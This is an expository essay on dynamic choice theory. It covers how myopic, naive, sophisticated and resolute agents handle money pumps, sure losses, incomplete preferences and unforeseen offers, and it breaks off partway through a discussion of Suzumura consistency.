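# Dynamic choice rules when future options are unknown

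## Decision trees, the rules of choice and sure loss

Dynamic choice theory studies series of choices in which what an agent picks now affects what it can pick later. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers and economists took up the subject because choices that are sensible one at a time do not always make a sensible series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a typical case in which a worker fully intends to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence each time a chance to save comes near. No single indulgence does much harm, but together they leave the worker poor.

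Decision theorists draw a dynamic choice problem as a decision tree. McClennen's *Dynamic choice problems* (1990) describes the convention in which a square marks a point where the agent chooses and a circle marks a point where chance decides. Branches connect these points and end at final outcomes, whose descriptions must include everything the agent cares about. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice point it might reach while following the plan.

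One can also write a decision tree as a table with a row for each plan. But some plans may not be open to the agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains with the story of Ulysses and the sirens. Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast, or he can sail past the island unbound. He most wants to hear the song unbound and then sail home, but he predicts that the song will change his mind and that he will stay on the island for good. In a table with a row for each plan, sailing unbound and then going home is the best option. If the table is changed to reflect his prediction, sailing unbound leads to life with the sirens, and being tied to the mast is better. Much of the argument about how to choose over time is about which of these tables to use.

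### Preferences and expected utility

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.

Incomplete preferences contain at least one preferential gap, which is easy to confuse with indifference. Unlike indifference, a gap remains when one option improves slightly. In the encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice, Kay ranks neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course above the other. If she were indifferent, a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday. But she still ranks neither above the other, even though she prefers seven days at the beach to six.

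Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational preference where outcomes are uncertain. According to the theory, there is a number u(o), the utility, for each outcome o, such that the agent ranks gamble X at least as high as gamble Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X. So an even chance of utility 10 or nothing is worth 5, and ranks above a certain 4. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, four axioms are enough to yield the theory, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Two of them are completeness and transitivity. Continuity, roughly, rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of them outweighs everything else. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles survive when one mixes the same chance of some third thing into both.

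Many people's preferences seem to violate independence. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, to avoid the risk of getting nothing, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each side. These preferences are complete and may be transitive, and they are a good test of the rules of choice.

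### Four rules of choice

Suppose this person faces a tree that begins with a chance point. With probability one third, the person gets nothing and the tree ends. Otherwise the person chooses between a certain $1 million and the toss of a fair coin for $3 million. At the start, the plan to toss the coin gives a one-in-three chance of $3 million, and the plan to take the million gives a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so the person prefers the plan to toss. At the choice point, when the first draw can no longer leave the person with nothing, the person prefers the certain million.

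Under **myopic choice**, an agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it will ever make. At the choice point, a myopic agent compares a guaranteed million with a coin toss and takes the million.

**Naive choice** means starting on the plan that now seems best, without asking whether one will later depart from it. A naive agent sets out intending to toss the coin. When the time comes, it reconsiders its remaining options, finds that it now prefers the million, and takes it.

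**Sophisticated choice** means predicting one's own later choices and taking them into account when choosing now. The method is backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would do at the last choice points, then treats those choices as fixed when it considers earlier points. In this tree a sophisticated agent also takes the million, but it knows beforehand that it will. If someone offered, before the draw, to bind it to the coin toss for a dollar, it would have a reason to pay, while a naive agent would see no need. Ulysses' request for the ropes is also sophisticated choice.

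**Resolute choice** means picking the best plan at the start and carrying it out, even if the agent later prefers to deviate from it. Only the resolute agent tosses the coin. McClennen proposed the rule, and its defenders typically have in mind preferences like these, which violate independence and would otherwise lead to trouble over time.

The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory treats naive and myopic choice as one approach, but Gustafsson separates them. A naive agent considers the whole tree but misjudges what it will do later, whereas a myopic agent considers only the choice in front of it. The difference matters when the question is how much of the tree the agent sees.

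The dispute over resolute choice concerns a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability: what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Backward induction assumes this principle, since it determines what the agent would do at the last choice point without regard to how the agent got there. The resolute agent with the coin in hand violates it, because the agent's reason for tossing the coin is a comparison of plans made before the draw. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against what one now prefers, all things considered, and the encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that doing so even makes sense.

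### The standard money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that an agent's own preferences lead it to accept, leaving it with a sure loss. The money-pump argument goes back to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955, and is usually made against cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Such preferences are less strange than they sound. In an example Gustafsson uses, A, B and C are cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. A drinker cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. So the drinker ranks A above B and B above C. But the drinker can taste the difference between A and C, and ranks C above A because of a sweet tooth.

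The pump also needs A−, a slightly worse copy of A, such as the same cup with a little less money. The agent ranks A above A− and A− above B. Ranking A− above B is a modest assumption, because anyone who really prefers A to B would give up some sum, however tiny, to have A instead. It also seems safe to assume that the agent ranks C above A−, since it ranks C above A.

The agent starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A. If the agent accepts, the trader offers B for C, and if the agent accepts again, the trader offers A− for B. The trading ends if the agent refuses any offer. The tree has three choice points and no chance points, and the agent has four plans: keep A, stop at C, stop at B, or accept everything and finish with A−.

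| Choice point | In hand | On offer | Myopic agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | Accepts, since C ranks above A | Accepts, since it will end with C and C ranks above A |
| 2 | C | B | Accepts, since B ranks above C | Refuses, since accepting would end in A− and C ranks above A− |
| 3 | B | A− | Accepts, since A− ranks above B | Would accept, but never gets here |

The myopic agent accepts all three trades and finishes with A−, so it has paid to get back the A it started with. In the encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice, a man named Alex pays a dollar each time he trades one type of computer for another. After three trades he owns the type he began with and has $97 of his original $100, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

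Naive choice does not reliably help. A naive agent must first pick the best plan, but there is no best plan when preferences are circular, with C beating A, B beating C, and A beating B. Gustafsson therefore uses a weaker test, which excludes an option only if another available option beats both it and everything it beats. A− fails this test because A beats both A− and B, the only option A− beats. The other three pass, so the naive agent may decide on B and accept the first two trades. At the third choice point, only B and A− remain. The agent prefers A− and so ends up paying for A.

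The sophisticated agent reasons backward, from the bottom of the table to the top. At choice point 3 it would swap B for A−, because it ranks A− above B and, by separability, the lost chance of keeping A does not count. Accepting B at choice point 2 would therefore lead to A−, so the agent would refuse, because it ranks C above A−. Accepting C at choice point 1 therefore means keeping C, which it ranks above A, so it makes that one trade and pays nothing. Foresight is enough to avoid a sure loss in the standard series of offers, but Gustafsson goes on to rearrange the offers so that backward induction also ends in A−.

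The resolute agent's choices depend on the plan it picks, and circular preferences do not single one out. By Gustafsson's weaker test, it may plan to keep A, to stop at C or to stop at B. Suppose it plans to stop at B. At choice point 3, the trader offers A−. The agent prefers A− to B but refuses, because accepting was not part of its plan, whereas the naive agent accepted. Under any of the three plans, the resolute agent never reaches A−, provided it can hold out when it would rather trade.

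### Sure losses and missed gains

An agent suffers a sure loss when it is certain to end up with something it ranks below what it would have had by refusing every offer. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins nothing is worse off than before, but the loss was not sure, because the ticket might have won. The myopic coffee drinker does suffer a sure loss, because the three trades would have left the drinker worse off however events turned out.

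An agent misses a sure gain when it ends with something it certainly ranks below what another available series of choices would have given. Every sure loss is also a missed sure gain, because the agent could have refused everything, but an agent can miss a sure gain without losing anything it had. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) makes much the same distinction, treating immunity to money pumps as a weaker goal than avoiding every strategy that some other strategy would beat no matter what happens.

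In the three-trade tree, foresight lets an agent with circular preferences avoid a sure loss, but the agent can't meet the stronger goal because it misses a gain wherever it stops. The sophisticated agent stops at C, although it prefers B and could have had it by accepting twice and then refusing. If it had stopped at B, it would have passed up A.

That is probably a fault in the preferences here, but Gustafsson warns against treating every missed gain as a sign of irrationality. He imagines an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money. The agent may stop at any point and keep the total, but if it accepts every offer for ever, it must hand everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, accepting one more offer would have brought more. An agent that simply prefers more money to less is therefore bound to miss a sure gain, and nobody would call that preference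 irrational. Gustafsson concludes that money-pump arguments should rest on sure loss alone. His example requires an endless tree, though. Where the number of plans is finite and the agent's preferences over them are complete and transitive, there is always a plan that no other plan outranks, so missing a sure gain is harder to excuse.

Losses can also be forced or unforced. A loss is forced if the agent's preferences require each step towards it, and unforced if they only permit each step. The myopic coffee drinker suffers a forced loss, because it strictly prefers what each trade brings to what it holds. Kay's preferences can lead to an unforced loss. Suppose she has booked the seven-day beach holiday and a friend offers to swap it for the painting course. She ranks neither above the other, so she may accept. The friend then offers a six-day beach holiday for the course. She ranks neither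 of these above the other, so she may accept again. She then has six days at the beach when she could have kept seven, though her preferences also permitted her to refuse either swap.

Gustafsson notes that this is a poor scheme for the trader, since Kay may well keep the painting course. He still argues that knowingly paying for what one could have kept is irrational, even when nothing compelled it. Some single choice in the series must then have been irrational, he argues, because nobody chooses a whole series at one moment. Others look for a rule of choice that keeps the gaps in preference and avoids the loss. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls an agent "unexploitable" if no series of offers can force it into a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if its preferences never permit a sure loss or a missed gain. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can be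 both, given a suitable rule.

*On Money Pumps*, a paper in *Games and Economic Behavior*, formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and "maximal opportunism", and proves that behaviour can have both properties while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. An argument that avoiding sure loss requires obeying expected utility theory therefore needs further premises. Separability is one of the premises Gustafsson uses.

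### Two proverbs and a known tree

Leonard Savage, the statistician who extended expected utility theory in 1954 to cases without known probabilities, used two proverbs to describe attitudes to future choices. "Look before you leap" means considering everything that might happen and settling now on a single plan for all of it, while "cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving a choice until it arises. Savage based his theory on the first, treating the choice of a plan as one decision made once and for all. He recognized that, taken to its limit, this approach would require people to choose a policy for their whole lives in every detail, and he thought they could not do this even for a picnic or a game of chess.

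Savage's answer was to confine the theory to what he called small worlds. The economist Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that in a small world, a person can examine in advance every situation they might conceivably have to deal with. Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else, and Binmore complains that many of Savage's successors routinely do so. Savage could offer no exact criterion for distinguishing a small world from the large one around it, so he left it to judgment and experience.

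Of the four rules, only myopic choice can be applied without knowing what choices will come later. Naive and resolute agents need the tree to compare plans, and a sophisticated agent needs it to reason back from the last choice point. The three-trade example supplied the whole tree. The sophisticated agent refused B only because it knew that an offer of A− would follow. If it had thought the offer of B was the last, it would have accepted B and then A−, just like the myopic agent. Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) belongs to a line of work on "truncated" trees, which end before the final outcomes and leave the agent to estimate the value of whatever comes after.

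Gustafsson holds that a money pump shows that an agent is irrational only if the agent knew the decision tree (the entire series of offers) in advance. Otherwise the agent may have lost only because someone else knew more, which need not show any defect in the agent's preferences. The example of Alex and his computers does not meet this condition, because the encyclopedia describes his trading opportunities as "unanticipated", and more of them may turn up at any time.

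## What an agent may not know about its future choices, and which losses count

Gustafsson holds that a money pump counts against an agent only if the agent knew the whole decision tree, a condition that excludes most of the trades people make. Someone who swaps a holiday or a used computer usually has some idea, whether detailed, vague or wrong, of what may come next. Whether a loss shows a fault in the agent's preferences or in its rule of choice depends on what the agent knew and when.

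### Four states of knowledge

Kay's friend again offers to trade the painting course for her seven days at the beach. If she accepts, the friend will later offer her six days at the beach for the course. Suppose we keep the offers and Kay's preferences fixed and vary only what she knows when the first offer arrives.

The agent may know every choice she will face. If the friend announces both swaps in advance, she can draw a tree with two choice points and see that accepting both would leave her a day short.

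Kay may face ordinary uncertainty, where she knows several possibilities and how likely each one is. For example, the friend can offer the six-day holiday only if a cousin cancels, and Kay puts the chance of that at one in four. She then considers two decision trees, one that ends with the course and one that continues to a second swap.

Kay may know that her list of possibilities is incomplete. Last year the same friend proposed a house swap and then a half share in a rowing boat, and she wouldn't have thought of either. She expects another proposal after the course but can't say what it will be. Economists call this awareness of unawareness.

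Or Kay may assume the friend's offer is the only one, so that a second swap never occurs to her. This differs from thinking a second swap very unlikely. If she had given it a small probability, she could raise that probability on hearing that the cousin was ill, but she has no probability to raise. Vierø (2021) points out in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* that in standard Bayesian learning, the set of possibilities is fixed and new information rules some of them out. When awareness grows, the set gets larger.

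### Folding several trees into one

Uncertainty about the tree needs no new theory, because Kay can combine her two trees into one by drawing a chance point after the branch on which she accepts the course. The tree ends there with probability three quarters and continues with probability one quarter to a second choice point, where she keeps the course or takes the six days.

Kay has to put the chance point where she learns the answer. If she put it at the beginning, with a separate first choice on each branch, she would be picturing herself as already knowing about the cousin when she decides on the first swap.

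The same method works for any number of trees. Suppose an agent considers trees T₁ to Tₙ possible, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and will find out which one it is in just after its first move. The value of a first move a is then

V(a) = Σ pᵢ · vᵢ(a),

where vᵢ(a) is the utility the agent expects from a in tree Tᵢ, given how it would choose from there. Take a traveller whose preferences have no gaps and who assigns utility 10 to the beach holiday and 9 to the course. This traveller thinks there is a one-in-four chance that anyone holding the course will be offered a longer beach holiday, worth 14. Keeping the beach holiday is worth 10, and accepting the course is worth ¾ · 9 + ¼ · 14 = 10.25. The traveller should accept, although the course on its own is worth less.

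The probabilities may depend on the agent's own plans. For example, the friend might make the second offer only to people who seem likely to take it, in which case Kay's plan for the second choice point affects her chance of reaching it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* assumes that this does not happen in its results on naive choice under uncertainty, but its results on sophisticated choice do not rely on that assumption.

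If Kay doesn't suspect a second swap, she has nothing to put after the chance point. If she expects something unlisted, she can draw a branch labelled "something else", but she can't fill in the choices that follow or their outcomes. She therefore has no vᵢ(a) to enter in the sum and no last choice point from which to start backward induction.

An outsider who knew the whole story could add the missing branch to Kay's tree, but that tree would not show the decision Kay faces. Petersen uses a pair of trees with the same structure to explain why. If the second swap is on Kay's tree from the start, she compares all three outcomes and rejects any plan that ends with six days, because seven were available. If the second swap is a surprise, she makes two separate decisions, first between seven days and the course, and later between the course and six days. She does not rank either option above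 the other in either decision.

### Can one set of possibilities contain the surprises?

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø think a label like "something else" can be very useful for modelling an agent that suspects its list of possible consequences is incomplete. In their earlier models, the agent always believed its list was complete, no matter how often it had been wrong before. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add one consequence to the list, written x and read as "none of the above". A state specifies which consequence each available action would have. With m actions and n known consequences, there are (n + 1)^m states, and x does not appear in n^m of them.

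Their example is a choice between two medicines for the same complaint, one established and one newly approved. Each may succeed, fail or have some long-term effect, x, that nobody has yet described. That makes nine states, five of which include x. The patient gives each state a probability and gives x a utility that represents fear of the unknown or excitement about it. A fearful patient who thinks the new medicine is more likely to lead to x has a reason to stay with the old one.

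Karni and Vierø derive these numbers from the agent's choices among bets, so they admit only bets that someone could later settle. A bet that promises "the unknown thing" can't be settled if nothing unknown has turned up. They therefore allow a bet to deliver x only in states that contain x.

When an undescribed effect appears, it is named and added to the list. The patient now has three known consequences, x means "none of these three", and the number of states rises from nine to sixteen. The old, fully described states keep the ratios between their probabilities, a rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism. The probability of further surprises may fall or rise. Each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer to discover, but discovering the structure of DNA led to questions that nobody could have asked before.

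Hammond rejects the idea that one set of states could cover everything that might come up. In his view, an agent may well suspect that its model leaves things out, but it can't write down a usable model of them all. His main illustration is the story of Ulysses, told as a series of growing decision trees. In the first tree, sailors who have never heard of the sirens can either pass close to the island and arrive early or go around it and arrive late. The sorceress Circe then reveals that those who pass close will hear a song and may stay and die. Next she mentions that wax would block the crew's ears, and finally that Ulysses can leave his own ears open if the crew ties him to the mast. A sailor with the first tree could have added a branch marked "something else", but he still wouldn't have known to bring wax.

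Hammond also thinks it does not help to imagine the tree after it has finished growing, because the same question arises about that tree. De Canson takes the opposite side in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejecting the argument, made by many philosophers, that orthodox Bayesian theory cannot accommodate awareness growth because catch-all propositions such as "none of the above" are defective. De Canson holds that this argument fails because becoming aware of something means learning to tell apart possibilities that the agent had previously lumped together.

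The two approaches are closer in practice than this suggests. Karni and Vierø use the utility of x to summarize what the agent can't describe, and Hammond uses an estimated value at the point where the tree breaks off. Hammond's formal treatment also covers only trees that stop growing after finitely many steps, so the theorist has a final set of states even though the agent never does.

For unforeseen offers, the more serious limitation is that Karni and Vierø model only the anticipation of new consequences, whereas a new offer is a new action. They leave new actions to future work, and Vierø also keeps the set of actions fixed when extending the model to many periods. Discovering a new action changes the set of states differently from discovering a new consequence. A third medicine would split each of the original nine states into three, according to whether it succeeded, failed or did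 something undescribed. Treating the friend's next proposal as an unknown consequence of accepting the course would require a utility for x that sums up all the choices that might follow, and Kay could not supply that number.

Perhaps no such number exists. *Awareness of Unawareness Begets Indecisiveness* models agents who cannot rank some of their options because they cannot assess how unknown consequences would affect their welfare. On this account, expecting consequences it has not listed can be enough to give an agent preferential gaps, even if it could rank everything it can describe.

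Petersen's classification avoids the dispute by sorting cases according to what the agent believes about the structure of its tree.

| The agent's view of the tree | In Kay's case | Treatment in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty: it knows the structure | The friend announces both swaps | A standard tree, with or without chance points |
| Uncertainty: it has beliefs about every possible structure | The second swap has a one-in-four chance | A known tree with chance points added |
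| Unawareness, fixed outcomes: an unforeseen choice leads only to outcomes already available | The friend unexpectedly offers the original seven days back | Separate results, for trees without chance points |
| Unawareness, new outcomes: an unforeseen choice leads to outcomes that were not in the tree | The friend unexpectedly offers six days | Separate results, for trees without chance points |

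Whether a surprise adds new outcomes matters for loss. If it adds none, the outcome the agent was heading for is still available and nothing has appeared that it ranks higher. The classification has no separate row for an agent that suspects its tree is incomplete. Such an agent has more information than Petersen's unaware agent, which gives no credence to further choices, but it cannot list the possible tree structures as an uncertain agent can.

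### Does a loss to unforeseen offers show a fault?

The argument that it does not has two premises.

1. A loss counts against an agent's preferences or its rule of choice only if they are what explains the loss.
2. A trader who knows more than the agent about coming offers can inflict a sure loss on an agent whose preferences and rule are in perfect order.

So when the trader knew of offers the agent could not foresee, the loss alone does not show that anything is wrong with the agent.

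The second premise is hard to deny. Suppose a woman sells a spare tent to her neighbour for $50. The neighbour has seen a notice about a school camping trip, and the next day sells the tent back to her for $80. She has paid $30 to own what she owned before, and having more coherent preferences would not have prevented the loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore require that the exploiter have no information the agent lacks. They also divide foresight into knowing in advance which offers are coming and being prudent enough to use that knowledge. Only a failure of prudence is a fault in the agent.

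The first premise needs more care, because a loss can result from both the agent's ignorance and its bad preferences. One way to separate the two is to remove the ignorance and see whether the loss remains. In the three-trade money pump it disappears, since a coffee drinker who knows all the offers and reasons backward stops at C. That pump alone therefore does not show that circular preferences are at fault.

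Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then construct one that does. The drinker has the same circular preferences and again starts with A. The trader first offers A−, in effect asking for a small gift of money. If the drinker refuses, the trader offers B for A, and after another refusal offers C for A. Accepting any offer ends the trading. At the last offer, the drinker would take C, which it ranks above A. Refusing B therefore leads to C, so the drinker would accept B, which it ranks above C. Refusing A− therefore leads to B, so the drinker, which ranks A− above B, pays at once to keep what it already had.

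In this series the drinker would do better if each offer came as a surprise. It would treat each offer as the last, so it would refuse A− and then B because it has A, and then accept C. It would end with its preferred cup and pay nothing. A lack of information therefore can't explain the loss in this series, although it does explain the loss in the three-trade series.

An agent may know the whole decision tree without knowing what it will choose at each point. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes an older pump in which the trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses. Backward induction leads to a loss there too, but only if the agent predicts that it would choose sensibly even at points it could reach only by choosing foolishly. An agent that had just acted foolishly might doubt that its next choice would be sensible. The newer pump avoids this problem because every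 move that backward induction recommends ends the trading.

Martin Peterson criticizes the equal-knowledge condition. In *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007), he argues against the idea that two things can be "on a par", with neither better and the two not exactly equal. He argues that if value guides choice, an agent may choose either of two things that are on a par, and an agent that uses this freedom can end up in a money pump. One reply is that a sensible agent would make a plan at the start and keep to it. Peterson answers that the agent may make its first choice without anticipating the second, and so without any plan.

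A puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden, which Bradley discusses in *Pick the sugar*, illustrates the objection. One box holds tickets for a safari and another holds tickets for a scuba holiday. You rank neither holiday above the other, and adding $50 to either would not change that. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one box home. Suppose you put the money in the safari box and then take the scuba box. You get the scuba holiday without the $50, when you could have had both. According to Bradley, Peterson holds that taking the scuba box is irrational whether or not you knew on Monday that you would face Tuesday's choice.

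It is not obvious that a surprised agent did anything wrong. If a stranger had put the $50 with the safari, taking the scuba tickets would have been reasonable. The boxes on Tuesday are the same in both cases. The only difference is that you could have put the money elsewhere, and separability makes that irrelevant. Anyone who accepts separability and thinks you may choose either of two unranked options should say that a surprised agent did nothing wrong on either day. Finding fault with the agent requires rejecting one of these claims, and Bradley reads Peterson as denying that preferences can leave options unranked.

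Bradley does not put much weight on the objection, because it is unclear when an agent that does not know its later options should have to make choices that fit together. He still states it as a requirement that a theory may try to meet. Under this requirement, which he calls "Accommodate Unanticipated Decisions", the agent's choices should cohere whether or not it anticipated them. His own proposal relies on commitments that an agent can take on without being conscious of them, as a person who accepts a statement is committed to consequences nobody has yet worked out.

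Kay's case suggests that ignorance excuses only some of her choices. When she gives up the seven days for the course, she can't know that a worse beach holiday will follow. But when the friend offers the six days, she remembers the seven and can see what she would end up with. The friend then knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. She can also keep the course, which she does not rank below her original holiday, and her preferences don't favour giving it up.

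The coffee drinker cannot avoid a loss this way in the three-trade series. At the third choice point it holds B and is offered A−, both of which it ranks below the A it started with. If it did not foresee the earlier offers, it learns the facts too late to avoid the loss.

Whether Kay's second swap is irrational therefore depends on whether the holiday she gave up may still count as a reason. Rabinowicz would probably say that it need not, since he suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement rather than a global one, and questions whether an exploitable agent must be irrational. A defender of Peterson could answer that a rule that ignores Kay's memory discards information that would save her a day's holiday without any other loss.

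### Which losses count against a rule

Three standards of loss are in play in these arguments, and they differ in who could have seen the loss coming.

The hardest kind of loss to prove is loss in every tree the agent considers possible. Suppose the friend has told Kay that after the course she will be offered either six or five days at the beach, and Kay's rule is to accept any swap her preferences permit. She doesn't know which tree she is in, but in both she will end with fewer than seven days. It makes no difference whether the friend knows which offer is coming. Kay can already work out that her rule leads to a loss, so ignorance doesn't excuse her if she follows it anyway.

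Showing that an agent loses only in the actual tree is a weaker criticism. Let k be what the agent keeps by refusing every offer, and o(T) what its rule yields in tree T. The first standard requires that the agent rank o(T) below k for every T it considers possible, whatever happens at the chance points. The second requires this only for the actual tree, which the agent may not have considered possible. Kay's loss when she accepts both swaps with no inkling of the second is of this kind, as are Alex's losses from unanticipated computer trades. The second standard measures how a rule performs, which is useful to anyone choosing a rule for a changing world. But a loss by this standard does not show that the agent reasoned badly at the start.

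An agent may also recognize a loss only in hindsight. Suppose Kay refuses the course and keeps her seven days, then learns that the friend had a ten-day beach holiday waiting for whoever took the course. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains a similar case and attributes the regret to unawareness rather than to gaps in preference. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between the first two options could just as easily have picked the wrong one. In Vierø's model, too, an agent may change course when it becomes aware of something new, yet still believe its original plan was right given what it knew. Vierø requires only forward-looking consistency, because no contingent plan is sure to stay optimal once the agent's awareness has grown.

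Petersen offers a test that separates such regrets from real failures when the tree has grown and contains no chance points. The agent has failed if it ended with an outcome that something else in the grown tree beats, and an outcome that nothing beats was still available after the surprise. If Kay finishes with six days, she fails, because seven days beat six and she could have kept the course. If she finishes with seven days and then hears about the ten, she passes, because the better holiday was no longer available. The test doesn't apply to the coffee drinker, because circular preferences make every cup worse than some other cup, and Petersen rules out such cycles from the start.

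By this test, an agent can be at fault in a series of choices it did not foresee, but only for what it did after the surprise. This supports part of Peterson's objection and keeps the equal-knowledge condition, as long as the condition is applied to each choice separately. But the test assumes that Kay's lost holiday bears on her second swap, which a defender of strict separability will not accept.

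### Expecting to be surprised

Few agents go long without any inkling that they will face options they haven't thought of. After several computer trades that he did not anticipate, Alex ought to expect another. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, find this puzzling, because an agent has no control over what it has failed to think of, and coming to think of it is always a surprise. Yet agents apparently learn to recognize the situations in which such surprises are more likely. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, proposes a model in which the agent can also expect different types of surprise in different situations. For example, Kay can't list her friend's future proposals, but she may have noticed that they tend to leave her worse off, while her sister's tend to turn out well.

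It is easier to blame Kay for following a rule that does badly when the next proposal comes than for any single choice she makes under it, because she keeps the rule knowing that surprises will come. But one unforeseen series of proposals in which the rule does badly is not enough to show that she is at fault. If she refuses every swap, she can never suffer a sure loss, because losses are measured against refusing everything, but she will miss the ten-day holiday when it is available. If she accepts every swap her preferences permit, she will get the ten-day holiday in that case, but she will end up with six days when the swaps lead there instead. Without knowing what is coming, she can't choose a rule that misses no gain.

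To criticize her rule fairly, one would also have to show that she had some reason to expect the kind of surprise it handles badly, and that she could have used another rule that handles it better without doing much worse elsewhere. Kay's habit of accepting any permitted swap is open to both criticisms if she knows her friend. She could instead decline whatever she ranks below something she has already given up, which requires her to remember past offers but not to know future ones. If her preferences are transitive and she follows this policy from the start, she will never have to refuse a swap she strictly prefers. The coffee drinker, under the same policy, would have to refuse B while holding C, although it prefers B, so it has at least some defence of its old rule.

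An agent with records can use them to estimate losses from offers it could not have foreseen. If one swap in five has led to an offer that a trader could not have listed, and those offers have cost it $40 on average under its present rule, it should count $8 against each new swap. A trader that ignores this figure is careless with evidence, but it does not show the incoherence that a money pump is meant to expose, because an average loss of $8 is not a sure loss.

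An agent can also be at fault for not investigating what it doesn't know. Hammond gives the example of an agency that plans to deepen a village well and finds, after a first cost-benefit analysis, that the extra pumping might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. The agency doesn't yet know how much water they would lose, but it can commission a survey before it drills. Hammond says that an agent that ignores the growth of its decision tree altogether lurches from one model to the next, "displaying hubris throughout".

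None of this helps an agent that knows only that some new option will appear. If Kay has just met her friend and has no idea whether the next proposal will be better or worse than what she holds, expecting a surprise gives her no reason to accept the first swap rather than refuse it. She can still remember what she gave up, which becomes useful once she gets the second offer.

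## Myopic choice among unforeseen offers

A myopic agent considers only the choice in front of it, so any guarantee we can prove for it holds for offers in any order, including offers nobody has thought of yet.

### One ranking, one exchange at a time

An agent with complete and transitive preferences starts with x₀. A trader proposes exchanges one after another, and the agent accepts an exchange only if it ranks the new item at least as high as what it holds. Any fee counts as part of the exchange, so the agent ranks a $20 painting course as the course together with $20 less in the bank.

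1. Before the first offer the agent holds x₀, which it ranks at least as high as x₀.
2. Suppose that after some number of offers it holds x, and ranks x at least as high as x₀. The trader now offers y.
3. If the agent refuses, it still holds x.
4. If it accepts, it ranks y at least as high as x. Since it ranks x at least as high as x₀, transitivity means that it ranks y at least as high as x₀.

Each trade the agent accepts gives it an option ranked at least as high as the one it gives up, and the ranking stays fixed. Repeating steps 2 to 4 therefore shows that, after any finite series of offers, the agent does not end up with an option ranked below the one it started with. It does not need to know which offers will come later, or even to remember x₀.

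The four steps use transitivity but not completeness. Completeness matters because many agents follow a looser rule of accepting anything they do not rank below what they hold. The two rules are the same if an agent's preferences are complete, but they differ if the agent has preferential gaps, and the looser rule can then lead to a loss.

The ranking must also stay fixed. The woman who sold her tent and bought it back at a higher price changed her ranking once the camping trip mattered to her. If she prefers more money to less, no single ranking would lead her to make both trades. The series of offers must end too. In Gustafsson's endless series, every trade is an improvement, but an agent that accepts forever incurs a penalty.

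The guarantee covers only losses, not missed gains. A myopic traveller who prefers a beach holiday to a painting course will keep the beach holiday, even if they could later exchange the course for something better than either.

### Suzumura consistency

A condition weaker than transitivity is enough to rule out forced losses. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed it in 1976. Write x ≽ y when the agent ranks x at least as high as y, and x ≻ y when it prefers x. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if, for any series of options,

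x₁ ≽ x₂, x₂ ≽ x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ ≽ xₙ together imply that xₙ ≻ x₁ is false.

Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle that contains a strict preference. It is weaker than transitivity but stronger than acyclicity, which rules out only cycles in which every preference is strict (Bossert and Suzumura 2009, *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*). When preferences are complete, Suzumura consistency is equivalent to transitivity.

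A variant of the coffee example in *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that someone with acyclic strict preferences can still lose money through a series of trades. A drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. The drinker may swap three lumps for two, then two for one, and then pay to get three back. The drinker's preferences permit the first two swaps but don't require them. The blog post *Money pumping* points out that a trader can make these swaps attractive by adding a tiny trinket to each and recovering the cost at the end. This works if the trinket is enough to break the indifference.

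In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves that a myopic agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences cannot be forced into a sure loss when outcomes are certain. A forced loss would require a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

A theorem of Suzumura's connects this result to the fixed-ranking argument. Preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when their gaps can be filled in to produce a complete, transitive ranking that keeps every existing preference and indifference. The agent need not have such a ranking in mind. But every trade its preferences require moves it to a higher-ranked option, so a series of required trades cannot leave it with an option ranked below the one it started with.

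In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) argues that incomplete preferences should meet this condition but need not be transitive. In his example, a teacher has only approximate marks for three students.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

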